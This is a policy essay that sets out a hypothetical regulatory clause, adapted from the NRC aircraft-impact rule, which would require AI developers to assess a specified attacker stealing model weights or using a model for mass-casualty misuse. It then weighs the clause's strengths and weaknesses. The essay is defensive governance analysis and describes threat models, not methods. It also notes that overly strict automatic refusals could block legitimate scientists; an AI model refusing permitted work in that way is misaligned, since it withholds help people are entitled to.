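The following clause is a hypothetical adaptation of 10 CFR 50.150, written for this comparison and not taken from any regulator or developer. All its figures are invented.

> (a) Before offering a covered model, and every six months while offering it, the developer shall assess an attack by the specified attacker. The developer shall assume that the attack happens.
>
> (b) The specified attacker is a team of ten skilled people with $5 million, one year and the most capable AI model on public sale at the time of the assessment. One of them has the access of an ordinary employee of the developer.
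>
> (c) The developer shall show by realistic tests and analysis that:
>
> (1) the attacker does not obtain a working copy of the model's weights; and
>
> (2) using the model as a customer does not make the attacker significantly more likely to succeed in a mass-casualty attack than the tools on public sale on 1 January 2024 would.
>
> (d) The developer may not rely on its staff to act within 24 hours of the first sign of an attack.
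>
> (e) The regulator shall review paragraph (b) every year. The existing text applies until the regulator changes it.

The clause works best against theft of model weights. The regulator chooses which attacker a developer must plan for, so the developer cannot pick a weak one or argue that thieves are unlikely to come. Many of the protections are also design choices, comparable to separating a reactor's pumps. A company can store the weights in fewer places or require several people to approve a copy, and these measures help regardless of how often thieves try.

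Paragraph (d) is more precise than the NRC's "reduced use of operator actions", and the speed of recent models supports it. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy in about five hours, so an attack that begins at night could be over before anyone reads the alarm. The 24-hour limit suits misuse less well, because planning a weapon may take months and a human reviewer who notices a suspicious pattern after two days could still prevent it. The limit leaves room for that reviewer, but a stricter one might push developers towards automatic refusals that also block legitimate scientists.

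Paragraph (c)(2) makes the clause hard to enforce. Two honest evaluators could disagree about what "significantly" means. Since neither could run the real experiment, they would have to test parts of the task with harmless substitutes and judge how much those parts matter to the whole. A developer could also pass because its testers were less inventive than the attacker. The regulator would need its own testers or an independent group to repeat the work, which the NRC did not require for aircraft impacts.

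Because paragraph (b) refers to the best model on sale, a developer that passed in April could fail in December without having changed anything. The NRC avoided this for reactors because owners might have had to rebuild walls. A company that runs its model on its own computers can change its filters or withdraw the model much more easily, so a changing standard is tolerable. The yearly review in paragraph (e) could also fall behind, but if a review were missed, the old description of the attacker would still apply. Under the US sunset rule, by contrast, the whole aircraft requirement lapses if the NRC does nothing.

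The approach fails for models whose weights the developer intends to publish. Paragraph (c)(1) then has no purpose, and nobody can recall the copies or make their users install better safeguards. A model that passes the test with the tools on sale that day could still enable an attack when combined with much better tools three years later. The regulator would have to decide before publication whether the model's capabilities would be acceptable without safeguards, and for how long.
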